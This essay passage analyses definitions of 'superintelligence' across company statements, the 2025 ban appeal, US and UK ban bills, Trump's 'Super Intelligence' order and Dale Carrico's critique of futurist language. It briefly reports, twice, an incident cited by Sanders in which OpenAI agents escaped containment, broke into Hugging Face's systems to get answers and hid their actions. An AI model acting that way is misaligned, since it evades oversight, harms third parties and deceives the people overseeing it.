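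"Personal superintelligence" therefore mainly describes a product and its purpose. An assistant could fit the description without being smarter than its user. For example, to suggest a good birthday present for a friend, it needs access to the user's messages more than scientific creativity.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft defines the company's version of superintelligence as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". This definition combines a vague level of ability with a purpose. Suleyman prefers systems that work within limits on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, to a single machine with unlimited autonomy. A system that excelled only at diagnosis would be superintelligent in one domain, but would not meet Bostrom's general definitions.

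The word "always" also makes safety part of the definition, so a very capable system that turned against people would not count as humanist superintelligence. Microsoft can't cite the definition as evidence that its systems will be safe, because it would first have to show that they meet it.

OpenAI comes closest to specifying a level of ability. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) described superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". That level depends on what counts as AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It points out that "humans" in company definitions like this one could mean the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person or an average.

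OpenAI's later statements often use "superintelligence" without defining it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the company was above all "a superintelligence research company". In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. To follow that advice, a company has to know which of its systems are superintelligent.

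### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies, published a short appeal. According to Wikipedia's article *Superintelligence ban*, the appeal calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The signers include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson.

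The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's 2014 definition but clearer about whom the AI is compared with, because "all humans" rules out a comparison with the average adult. The phrase could still mean either that the AI outperforms each person separately or that it outperforms everyone working together.

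On either reading, the prohibition would not cover the models of late 2026, since people still do some intellectual work better than they do. It would forbid a laboratory from building a superintelligence even if the laboratory never released it. But developers usually learn how capable a model is by testing it after training, so it is unclear whether a company would break the prohibition by starting a training run with a 5 percent chance of producing a superintelligence. A criminal law has to settle such questions, which an appeal to governments can leave open.

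A March 2026 draft of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, quotes the statement's call for a prohibition (Senate Legislative Counsel, 2026). The bill would halt the construction of new AI data centers. Six months later, Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence itself.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes the bill's aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control".

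Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligence, according to the sponsors' summary. People who tried to get around the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them. The summary lists three ways a system could qualify as a superintelligence.

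The first definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human mental abilities in "a broad range of domains or tasks". This is weaker than Bostrom's 2014 definition, which requires a system that "greatly exceeds" humans in "virtually all domains". Here, equalling humans is enough, and a broad range can be much less than virtually all domains.

If "human" means a typical adult, a machine that only equaled a typical adult at every mental task would meet the clause, though most writers would call it AGI. Fletcher and Khan quote Google's definition of AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and almost anything that met this definition would also meet the clause. Read literally, the summary would therefore ban AGI as superintelligence.

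The phrase "domains or tasks" makes the definition even easier to meet. A program that translates between any two of 100 languages can do 9,900 tasks, if each direction counts separately, but they all belong to one domain. A prosecutor and a defense lawyer could disagree over whether that is a broad range of tasks or one skill.

Descriptions of the bill from later in September give a narrower definition. Cappelletti (2026) writes in the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes another version from Sanders's office, "AI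 systems that surpass human intelligence". None of the three mentions systems that only match people. If the bill follows these descriptions, a machine that equaled a typical adult would be legal, but one slightly better than people at 51 percent of tasks might not be, even though it would fall far below Bostrom's standard.

**Easy modification.** The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the first level. This clause would keep a company from building a superintelligence, disabling a few of its skills and selling the rest, but the company would have to judge what others could do to its model. They might train it for another week, connect it to a laboratory robot or arrange a thousand copies of it in a team. "Easily" could mean easy for a hobbyist or for a company with a billion dollars. The clairvoyant in the earlier test could see every modification that people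 ever made, but not whether an untried one would have worked. News reports on the September 23 text do not mention the clause, so the sponsors may have dropped it.

**Disempowering humanity.** The third way to qualify is to have "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". According to Cappelletti, the bill also covers the ability to destroy humanity. This clause doesn't compare machines with people, so a program that could shut down power grids and armies everywhere but couldn't write a letter would count as a superintelligence under it, though not under any of the scholarly definitions.

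This clause fits the sponsors' aim best, since they object to machines that people cannot control, and a very intelligent machine might be controllable. It is also the hardest to test, because nobody can safely let a system try to overthrow a government, and evaluators would have to infer the answer from smaller experiments. The word "undermining" adds to the difficulty. If undermining is enough on its own, a program that writes persuasive false rumors about an election might qualify. The summary more naturally means undermining severe enough to help disempower humanity, but it doesn't define how severe that is.

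### Whether the ban could reach systems on sale

The summary's first clause could plausibly cover the best commercial models of late 2026. They write, translate, program and solve mathematical problems at least as well as a typical adult, and it would be hard to deny that this is a broad range of tasks. AI executives have made similar claims, which a prosecutor could quote. Fletcher and Khan report that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, compared Claude's coding with that of the company's top engineers, and that Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, claimed in court filings against OpenAI that its GPT-4 models had already achieved a form of AGI.

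The case is much weaker if "human" means a competent professional, because the best models fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. It is even weaker under the later wording, which requires a model to do better than people in most domains or tasks.

| System | Sponsors' summary | Bill text, as Stan describes it | 2025 Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that equals a typical adult at every mental task and surpasses nobody | Banned, if "human" means a typical adult | Allowed | Allowed |
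| The best models of late 2026 | Probably banned, on the same reading | Unclear | Allowed |
| A model below human level that a week of training would make far better than everyone at nearly everything | Banned | Unclear until someone does the training | Only the extra training is clearly banned |
| A program that could disable every government and do nothing else | Banned | Banned | Allowed |

Other parts of the bill could apply more directly to current systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign that the new regulator should watch for.

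The difference matters because some existing systems have deceived people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide their actions. If the bill bans every system that can deceive humans, it would ban those agents even though they are not superintelligent by any of the scholarly definitions.

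The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which Stan reports means AI trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But the threshold isn't especially high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

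### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on September 8. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), it would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". This phrase doesn't define "superintelligence". Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Members often introduce such bills with little more than a title and publish the full text later.

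The American summary forbids people to "develop or deploy" a superintelligence, and the British wording adds "operation". The British ban might therefore cover a British company that ran, for its own use, a superintelligence built abroad, although "deploy" could cover that too. How many systems the ban would reach depends on the definition of superintelligence. It would affect no existing product under the 2025 Statement's wording, but might affect several under the American summary's.

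More than 70 members of both houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and pursue an international agreement. Sobel said he wanted "a clear framework where superintelligent AI cannot be created". The government replied that it did not support the bill, and backbench bills rarely become law without its help. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate, for November 13.

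### Fair notice and fixed thresholds

The US Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a law violates due process if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Later decisions added a second concern, that a vague law lets police and prosecutors choose whom to punish. Both concerns apply to a ban on systems that "match or exceed" humans. An engineer risking 20 years in prison would have to guess which humans and which tasks a jury would consider, and an administration could use the loose wording against a company it disliked.

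In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. It objected that judges had to imagine an ordinary instance of each crime and then estimate how dangerous it was. A court applying the clause on disempowering humanity would likewise have to imagine an attempt to overpower humanity and estimate whether it would succeed.

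But vague words don't automatically make a law invalid. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law, although businesspeople had to judge which restraints on trade were unreasonable. Federal drug law bans substances "substantially similar" to listed drugs, because chemists had been evading the list by slightly altering molecules. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Court held that prosecutors under that law must prove the defendant knew what he was dealing with, and said this requirement reduces the problem of vagueness.

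Like the drug rule, the clause on easy modification is meant to stop people from evading a ban with small changes. The bill might also survive more easily if it punished only people who knew they were building a superintelligence. The summary sets penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the law, and an attempt normally requires intent. This requirement would protect a developer who was surprised by a model's abilities, but it would also give developers a reason not to test their models too closely.

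A precise threshold makes it easier for companies to know whether a law covers them. A company can count the operations in a training run, and the European Union's AI Act already uses the same figure of 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. But a company could evade the threshold by training two models with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each and making them work together. The number also goes out of date. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 6 × 10²³ operations. The law would not cover that new model, but it would still cover larger ones that were no more dangerous than before.

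A number can also measure the wrong thing. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to check than whether a machine is "human-level", but a company can make large profits from mediocre software and might make none from a brilliant machine.

The bill is meant to combine the two approaches, with a broad definition for the permanent ban and a number for the temporary pause. It would also create a department, advised by a board of experts, to write the detailed rules. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. This addresses the problem of notice well, because a company unsure whether its model counted could ask before building it. But it works only if the department's rules also settle what the criminal ban covers. If prosecutors could bring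 charges before the department had written any rules, engineers would still have to guess what was banned.

Sanders and Casar instead argue mostly that the matter is urgent. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products. Casar said that letting companies rely on voluntary commitments and their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Some AI company employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong".

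If a mistake could be irreversible, it makes sense to limit AI early and to accept a ban that is somewhat too broad, but the ban can still be clearly defined. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

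### Trump's "Super Intelligence"

On September 22, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* objected that the term already meant something entirely different.

Trump then asked his followers on his social network, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). On September 29, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc also reports that Trump posted a document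 bearing the signatures of six technology executives, including Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes a separate "SI accord" with the industry.

The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order gives "super intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Spam filters and programs that recommend films both meet this definition. It is the weakest of all the definitions because it requires no comparison with humans.

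Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. The order would not extend the bill's ban to spam filters, because the bill has its own definition. Wiley warns that federal language may now diverge from state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programs. Readers could also be confused. A federal report that "super intelligence" is already in use in hospitals would be true under the order, but someone who knew the word from Bostrom could think it meant that machines had surpassed humanity.

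The new name spread quickly within the government. Wiley reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, was already updating its communications. On October 4, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence would lead a group including Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

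The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of SI, including any changes to the current definition of AI. The next day, the Russian state outlet Sputnik published *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). The order binds only federal agencies, and only Congress can change the definition in the statute.

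## Whether the words mainly signal membership in a group

When an American official writes "Super Intelligence" in a press release, she shows that her agency is following Trump's order but gives no information about how capable a machine is. Dale Carrico has argued since the 2000s that futurists' words work in a similar way. He taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, and was a fellow of the IEET, which Bostrom had helped to found, so he knew some of the people he was criticizing. He mainly criticizes transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging, and "singularitarians", whose hopes or fears center on the singularity.

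### Carrico's argument

Carrico calls the futurists' largest goals "superlative". *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (Carrico, 2007) pairs each goal with both an attribute that theologians give to God and something ordinary that people already value.

| Attribute of God | Futurist goal | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Well-supported knowledge |
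| Omnipotence | Superlongevity | Healthcare that patients freely choose |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Shared wealth |

On this account, the goal gets its emotional force from the religious idea and whatever sense it has from the ordinary one. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) groups the singularity with superintelligence, and uploading with medical enhancement and the hope of living forever. He writes that futurists take real problems such as network security and access to healthcare and inflate them into promises of transcendence.

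He makes the signalling claim most directly in a 2009 post on his blog, Amor Mundi. The wish to live for thousands of years in a robot body has no specifiable effect on conduct, he writes, beyond "signaling membership in certain sub(cult)ures of futurological faith". His argument can be laid out in four steps:

1. Superlative goals do not guide what anyone does in practice.
2. They sound credible because they borrow from ordinary medicine, computing and manufacturing.
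3. Without practical effects or credibility of their own, they offer only the pleasure of belonging to a group that shares them.
4. People therefore use the words mainly to show that they belong.

Carrico objects when people present a faith as science, or when those who claim to know "The Future" try to replace political argument among everyone who will have to live in it. He doesn't accuse futurists of lying, and he doesn't object to faith or fandom in themselves. He is an atheist who says he does not look down on religious people, and he loves science fiction.

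### The exchange with Anissimov

Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger who was with the Singularity Institute in 2007, argued with Carrico for several years. He first took "superlative" to mean the belief that technology can cause extreme, sweeping change. Anissimov found it odd that Carrico identified with a community that believed this when Carrico himself seemed not to. In Amor Mundi's *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* (2007), Carrico replied that he expected sweeping change too, and that he did not identify with transhumanists. He said he was criticizing people who neglect current problems for an idealized distant future, give that future a religious meaning, and identify with it instead of debating it. When asked whether molecular manufacturing (building objects atom by atom) was possible, he granted that it was logically possible and asked, "So what?"

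One commenter on the post gave the example of some enthusiasts who thought nanotechnology would end water shortages, because people could cover deserts with solar panels and use the power to take the salt out of seawater. But people often lack water for political and economic reasons, which a new machine would not remove, and the scheme would also damage the environment. This is a good objection to a careless policy argument, but it leaves open whether anyone could build the machine.

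Another commenter asked Carrico for a critique of singularity predictions that was "about the world itself" and not about the people who believed them. The request was fair, because Carrico had called the singularitarians foolish about intelligence without explaining in that discussion where they went wrong. His 2013 essay argues that champions of AI had repeatedly expected it too soon, that they ignored the social and bodily sides of intelligence, and that adding transistors would no more produce a superintelligence than adding abacuses to a pile. Later events have weakened this case, since computers now translate, write programs and prove difficult theorems. But he was right that transistors alone would not be enough, because researchers also had to find better methods.

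In 2009, Anissimov embraced Carrico's description. Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance* reprints part of his post, in which he calls the three goals "a perfect summary of what we want and need". He proposed to achieve superlongevity by repairing the molecular damage of aging faster than it builds up, and superabundance with programmable machines that copy themselves. He thought success "seemingly inevitable" if civilization continued to progress. Carrico answered that this talk of inevitability was what made the movement resemble a fundamentalist religion.

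The following year, Anissimov declared that transhumanism had "already won", because billions of people would love to upgrade their bodies and extend their youth. Carrico replied that transhumanists had no robot bodies, immortality pills or desktop nanofactories to show for it. Anissimov (2010), in *Shiny Robot Bodies, Sentient Devices, “Immortality Pills”, Immersive Holodecks, Desktop Nanofactories, Etc*, conceded that none of these existed but pointed to useful steps towards them. Japanese engineers were developing a $10,000 powered suit to help elderly farmers, phones were becoming more capable, and hobbyists were improving 3D printers. He wrote that visions of the far future inspired some of this work.

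Anissimov's examples vary in strength. A country with many elderly farmers has reason enough to build a powered suit, and he offers no evidence that its designers were thinking about robot bodies. He is more convincing about the SENS Foundation, which looked for ways to clear harmful waste from aging cells, and the Methuselah Foundation, which offered prizes for rejuvenating mice. People who try to reverse aging in mice are acting on a goal that most doctors don't share.

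### Truisms or articles of faith

Carrico also presents Anissimov with a dilemma in the 2009 post. If "superlongevity" means better healthcare, nearly everyone already favors it, and nobody needs to join a movement to say so. If it means something at odds with what doctors and researchers practice, it has nothing to do with science and is an article of faith. The same dilemma applies to superintelligence and better software.

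The first half of the dilemma applies easily to Anissimov's declaration of victory, because he could count billions of people as transhumanists only by setting the bar so low that wanting to stay young was enough. Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist, tried to escape the dilemma differently. In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009), he agrees that superlatives are nonsensical and do practical harm, but denies that transhumanism depends on them. According to Cannon, Carrico thinks transhumanism without superlatives is merely Carrico's own politics of universal healthcare and reproductive choice.

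But a goal can take an ordinary aim to an extreme without being a truism or a faith. By the 1960s, every public health official wanted fewer cases of smallpox. The World Health Organization aimed to eradicate the disease, so health workers had to do more than vaccinate most people. They had to search for the remaining outbreaks and vaccinate everyone around each patient, until the last natural case in 1977. The goal was not a truism, since many experts had doubted that eradication was possible. Nor was it a faith, because a single continuing outbreak would have shown that the campaign had not yet succeeded.

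Some claims about AI are controversial, could turn out to be false, and would give a laboratory reasons to do things that a maker of ordinary software would not do. One example is "AI will do most of the work of AI research by 2030". "Technology will solve all our problems" has none of these features. Carrico's dilemma works against claims of this second sort, and the transhumanists he quotes made many such claims.

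### Do the goals guide conduct?

In 2009, Carrico wrote that groups such as the Singularity Institute had no "serious grant money at their disposal". By July 2022 the institute, under its new name, had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $1.5 million from two other funders, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It is hard to argue that paying research salaries for several years had no effect on what people did, even though the budget was small by the standards of AI companies and a skeptic could say that donors, too, were paying to belong.

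Companies' safety procedures are better evidence, because they require work that the ordinary version of the goal would not. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for progress that AI itself has accelerated, and METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company measuring that acceleration. The threshold makes sense only if somebody takes the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, since a firm that thought of its product as office software would have no reason to treat faster development as a possible danger.

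In other cases, it is less clear whether the words do more than signal membership in a group. Meta's "personal superintelligence" may be little more than a new name for an assistant the company would have built anyway. Neuroscientists have ordinary reasons to map a fly's brain, so their budgets are weak evidence of interest in uploading. A test of whether a model has kept one animal's memories is better evidence, because it is useful mainly to people who care about emulating individuals. Legislators in Washington and London have proposed banning superintelligence, but a bill with little chance of passing can also be a signal to voters.

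Carrico's first premise is therefore false for superintelligence today and doubtful for uploads. It was more plausible when he wrote it. In 2007, he told singularitarians to worry about "actually-existing malware" instead of imaginary bad robots. By 2026, the two concerns had begun to overlap. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into another company's systems. Those agents were not superintelligent, but people who had spent years thinking about machines that evade control had been preparing for a problem that was at least partly real.

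### Borrowed credibility

The second premise has more support. The announcement of an "uploaded" fruit fly used sound research on neural wiring to make a promise of life after death seem more credible. Carrico also makes the fair point that loose talk of nanotechnology made it harder to discuss the regulation and funding of real research on very small materials.

Citing ordinary science in support of a larger claim is a fault only if the results don't support that claim. A better heart drug is almost no evidence that people will live for a thousand years, since it leaves cancer, dementia and the rest of aging untouched. A program that improves the methods used to train its successor is some evidence for an intelligence explosion, though it doesn't show how far the process would go. Critics have to examine each case, which they can't do with Carrico's general argument.

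The religious resemblance proves less than he suggests. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began from a tiny, dense state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the idea partly because it reminded them of creation. Astronomers settled the matter by observing the sky. The main definitions of superintelligence, Good's and Bostrom's, also describe a machine that is far better than people at intellectual work, not one that is omniscient. Such a machine could still make mistakes and fail at many things.

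### Signalling and referring at once

Even if people use these words to show that they belong to a group, the words can still refer to something. Someone who says "soccer" probably comes from a different country than someone who says "football", but both may be talking about the same match. AI safety writers use "FOOM" as slang for a very sudden rise to superintelligence. The word identifies the speaker as an insider, but it also refers to a possible event.

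Carrico comes close to accepting this in his 2013 essay. He writes that transhumanists are "kinds of people" who signal their identity through their arguments, that they "do not just make claims", and that it is obviously best to judge arguments on their merits. This position is more modest than the one in his 2009 post, where he called signalling the "actual substance" of such beliefs. The earlier position would give readers a reason not to check transhumanists' claims at all, but the modest one is correct and useful. For example, a reader who knows that an author runs a company that freezes the dead, as Max More did, has a reason to check that author's claims about immortality with extra care.

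Critics of transhumanism also use words to signal which group they belong to. Carrico's favorite phrase for his opponents is "Robot Cult". The New Atlantis, whose writers are also critical of transhumanism, complained that repeating it "just makes him sound as insular as his targets". One of the magazine's writers made a similar complaint about Anissimov, on the transhumanist side, in *Looking for Serious Debate*, calling him intellectually lazy for dismissing an argument by labelling it religious. Both sides used the charge of being religious to quickly dismiss opponents as unserious.

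*Know Thy Futurist*, an article in Boston Review, sorted futurists into four groups by whether they were optimists and whether they believed in a singularity. In a 2017 reply on Slate Star Codex, *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander complained that the article described the sex, race and wealth of each group in detail but didn't address whether the groups' predictions were true. He compared this to choosing between two kinds of climate scientist, one worried about flooded cities and the other about more frequent hurricanes and spreading deserts, by asking about their ethnicity. He also denied that the groups were enemies, pointing out that a 2017 conference organized mainly by people interested in the far future gave a lot of time to bias in present-day algorithms.

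His summary is hostile and deliberately funny, so it is a poor guide to the article as a whole. But the objection is sound. Knowing who believes a forecast can suggest where to look for bias, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong.

Alexander also said the article got the meaning of "singularity" wrong. He defined it as the point where technological progress becomes nearly infinitely fast and nobody can predict what follows. His definition combines two of the nine meanings in Sandberg's list, one of which almost nobody defends. Bostrom and Chalmers would not have recognized it as their subject. Alexander's argument against judging people by their group was good, but in making it he treated one contested definition as something any informed person would know.

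Skeptics can also benefit from their position. Tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on the evidence that smoking causes cancer, because doubt delayed regulation. A company that sells AI has a similar motive to call superintelligence a fantasy whenever a legislature considers restrictions. Governments cut funding for AI in the 1970s after early promises failed, and a researcher who remembered those years might avoid grand words to protect the field. Some skeptics have neither motive, and a person with a motive may still be right. But if the signalling argument discredited believers, it would discredit many skeptics too.

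### Dropping "singularity"

The claim that a word mainly signals group membership predicts that people will stop using it when it begins to associate them with the wrong group, even if they keep the idea. The rival explanation, that some words are too ambiguous, predicts that people will drop a word when it causes misunderstandings and replace it with a more precise one.

The Singularity Institute changed its name in January 2013. According to its announcement (MIRI, 2013), Singularity University, a separate organization, had acquired the institute's annual Singularity Summit the month before, and the institute had agreed to a new name so that people would not confuse the two. It did market research before choosing "Machine Intelligence Research Institute". Researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute's mission stayed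 the same, to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". A month later, MIRI wrote that its new website reflected a recent shift away from "movement-building".

Much of this fits the signalling claim. The institute worried about how the name would look to researchers, and it changed the name but kept the idea. The new name was also less precise, since "machine intelligence" could include a spam filter, and the institute considered that an advantage. But the agreement with Singularity University would have required a new name even if "singularity" had been a respectable word. An organization's name is also a special case, because its main purpose is to make an impression.

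On the forum LessWrong, a commenter in the discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* wrote that the word "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations".

The renaming is a problem for the strong version of Carrico's claim. If the belief had been nothing more than a signal, little of it should have remained once the institute gave up the signal, yet its staff kept working on the same problem. Carrico had noticed the same pattern in Bostrom's career. Bostrom helped to found the World Transhumanist Association and the IEET and then became director of the Future of Humanity Institute. Carrico observes that each organization was more distant from the movement than the last, while the intellectual concerns stayed much the same. He presents this as a reason to read Bostrom's papers partly as promotion, but it is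 equally a reason to think that the concerns do not depend on the label. Someone could reply that the new names merely signal membership in a more respectable group, but then both keeping a word and dropping it would count as signalling, and no evidence could count against the claim.

The ambiguity explanation better fits AI safety writers' move away from "singularity". AISafety.info reports that people have used the term inconsistently and that the AI alignment community no longer uses it much. It lists several alternatives, including "intelligence explosion", "hard takeoff" and "sharp left turn" (when an AI's abilities spread quickly to new fields but its good behavior does not). Each refers to a narrower event than "singularity", as the ambiguity explanation predicts. In 2014, Bostrom gave a similar reason for avoiding the word.

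The new terms can also mislead. The researcher Paul Christiano predicts a "slow takeoff", but he expects it to end in extremely fast growth and thinks an intelligence explosion very likely. A newcomer could easily take "slow" to mean decades of calm.

"Superintelligence" had the same transhumanist associations as "singularity", but AI safety writers kept it. Ambiguity can explain why they treated the two words differently, since "singularity" has several separate meanings, whereas "superintelligence" is mostly vague. The signalling claim can explain this only with an extra assumption, such as that Bostrom's position at Oxford made "superintelligence" respectable. Transhumanists still use the word too. HedWeb's 2026 essay *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness* builds its program on three "supers", though happiness has replaced abundance.

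The move away from "singularity" is also incomplete. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, put "a singularity story" in the title of the May issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 458* (Clark 2026), so the word is still usable among people who build AI. In the same issue, he divides people into those who "explore the future" and those who "retreat from the present" by dismissing AI, which invites readers to decide which group they belong to.

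These cases can't fully separate the two explanations. A better test would compare the words the same writer uses for the same event in a technical paper, a grant application and a post to friends. If the words changed with the audience but the descriptions stayed equally precise, that would be strong evidence of signalling.

### Studies of futurist communities

For *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, read popular books by authors such as Moravec and Kurzweil and interviewed robotics researchers and users of the virtual world *Second Life*. He found a pattern also present in Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, in which believers feel trapped in a divided universe and expect to enter a new one in perfected bodies. Geraci also argued that such books win prestige and support for research. If he is right, the language has practical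 effects even when its promises are false, which is a problem for Carrico's first premise.

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied tweets by people who said they had been "blessed by the algorithm", for instance when an airline seated them beside an empty row. In *Blessed by the Algorithm* (2020), she treats these remarks, many of them half joking, as signs that people think about AI in implicitly religious ways. Most people who make such remarks are presumably not singularitarians, so religious language about AI is an unreliable sign of membership in any particular movement.

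Anthropologists have also attended futurist events. *Health beyond the carbon barrier* describes a mock trial in 2007 that had neither a plaintiff nor a defendant. Terasem, a transhumanist group, presented a scenario and called expert witnesses, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, More, Anissimov and several bioethicists. The witnesses were there to argue about a question, though such an event also helps a community hold together. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, an overview for an encyclopedia of anthropology, says the movement's core argument is that a mind ultimately consists of information. Uploading depends on that claim, and philosophers outside such movements argue for and against it.

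In *Life, but not as we know it*, Goode (2018) draws on films, viral videos and popular books about the future, and concludes that the singularity is "as much prophecy as prediction". One of his examples is a television documentary in which the physicist Michio Kaku tells an audience of fans with toy lightsabers that people will merge with machines and become "like the Gods". Goode doesn't want to get rid of such stories, however. He argues that they draw the public into debates about a difficult subject, which accurate information alone would not do.

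The most disputed of these studies is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres traced ideas, people and money from one movement to another, and argued that the race to build AGI has roots in eugenics. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), Eli Sennesh and James Hughes had already objected that earlier versions of this argument lumped together people with conflicting politics and overlooked a long tradition of left-wing futurism.

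Shared founders and funders are good evidence that a network exists, but weaker evidence that everyone in it wants the same thing. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's long dispute about the speed of AI progress shows how far members can disagree. In *The Funhouse Mirror Has Two Faces* (Amor Mundi, 2013), Carrico himself describes transhumanism as a tiny, marginal "subculture or fandom" and mocks a claim that it was sweeping the world. A critic now has to explain how words from such a small group reached the US Senate, and some other explanations for loose language account for this better than signalling does.

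### Other reasons for loose words

The philosopher W. B. Gallie described one kind of dispute over words in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). Some words, such as "art" and "democracy", both describe a thing and praise it. They also cover several qualities, which people rank differently. One person calls a country democratic because it holds fair elections, and another disagrees because a few rich families own the newspapers. They might agree on every fact about the country and still argue, because each wants the word of praise for what they value most.

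Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies this idea to AGI. Calling something intelligent is a compliment, intelligence has many parts, and rivals know they are using the word differently, so more evidence about what machines can do will not settle the argument by itself. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, particularly the one that requires rivals to recognize a shared example. "Superintelligence" has the same difficulty, because no one has built one to serve as the example. "Robot" hardly fits, because people who disagree about whether a washing machine is a robot are seldom defending rival values.

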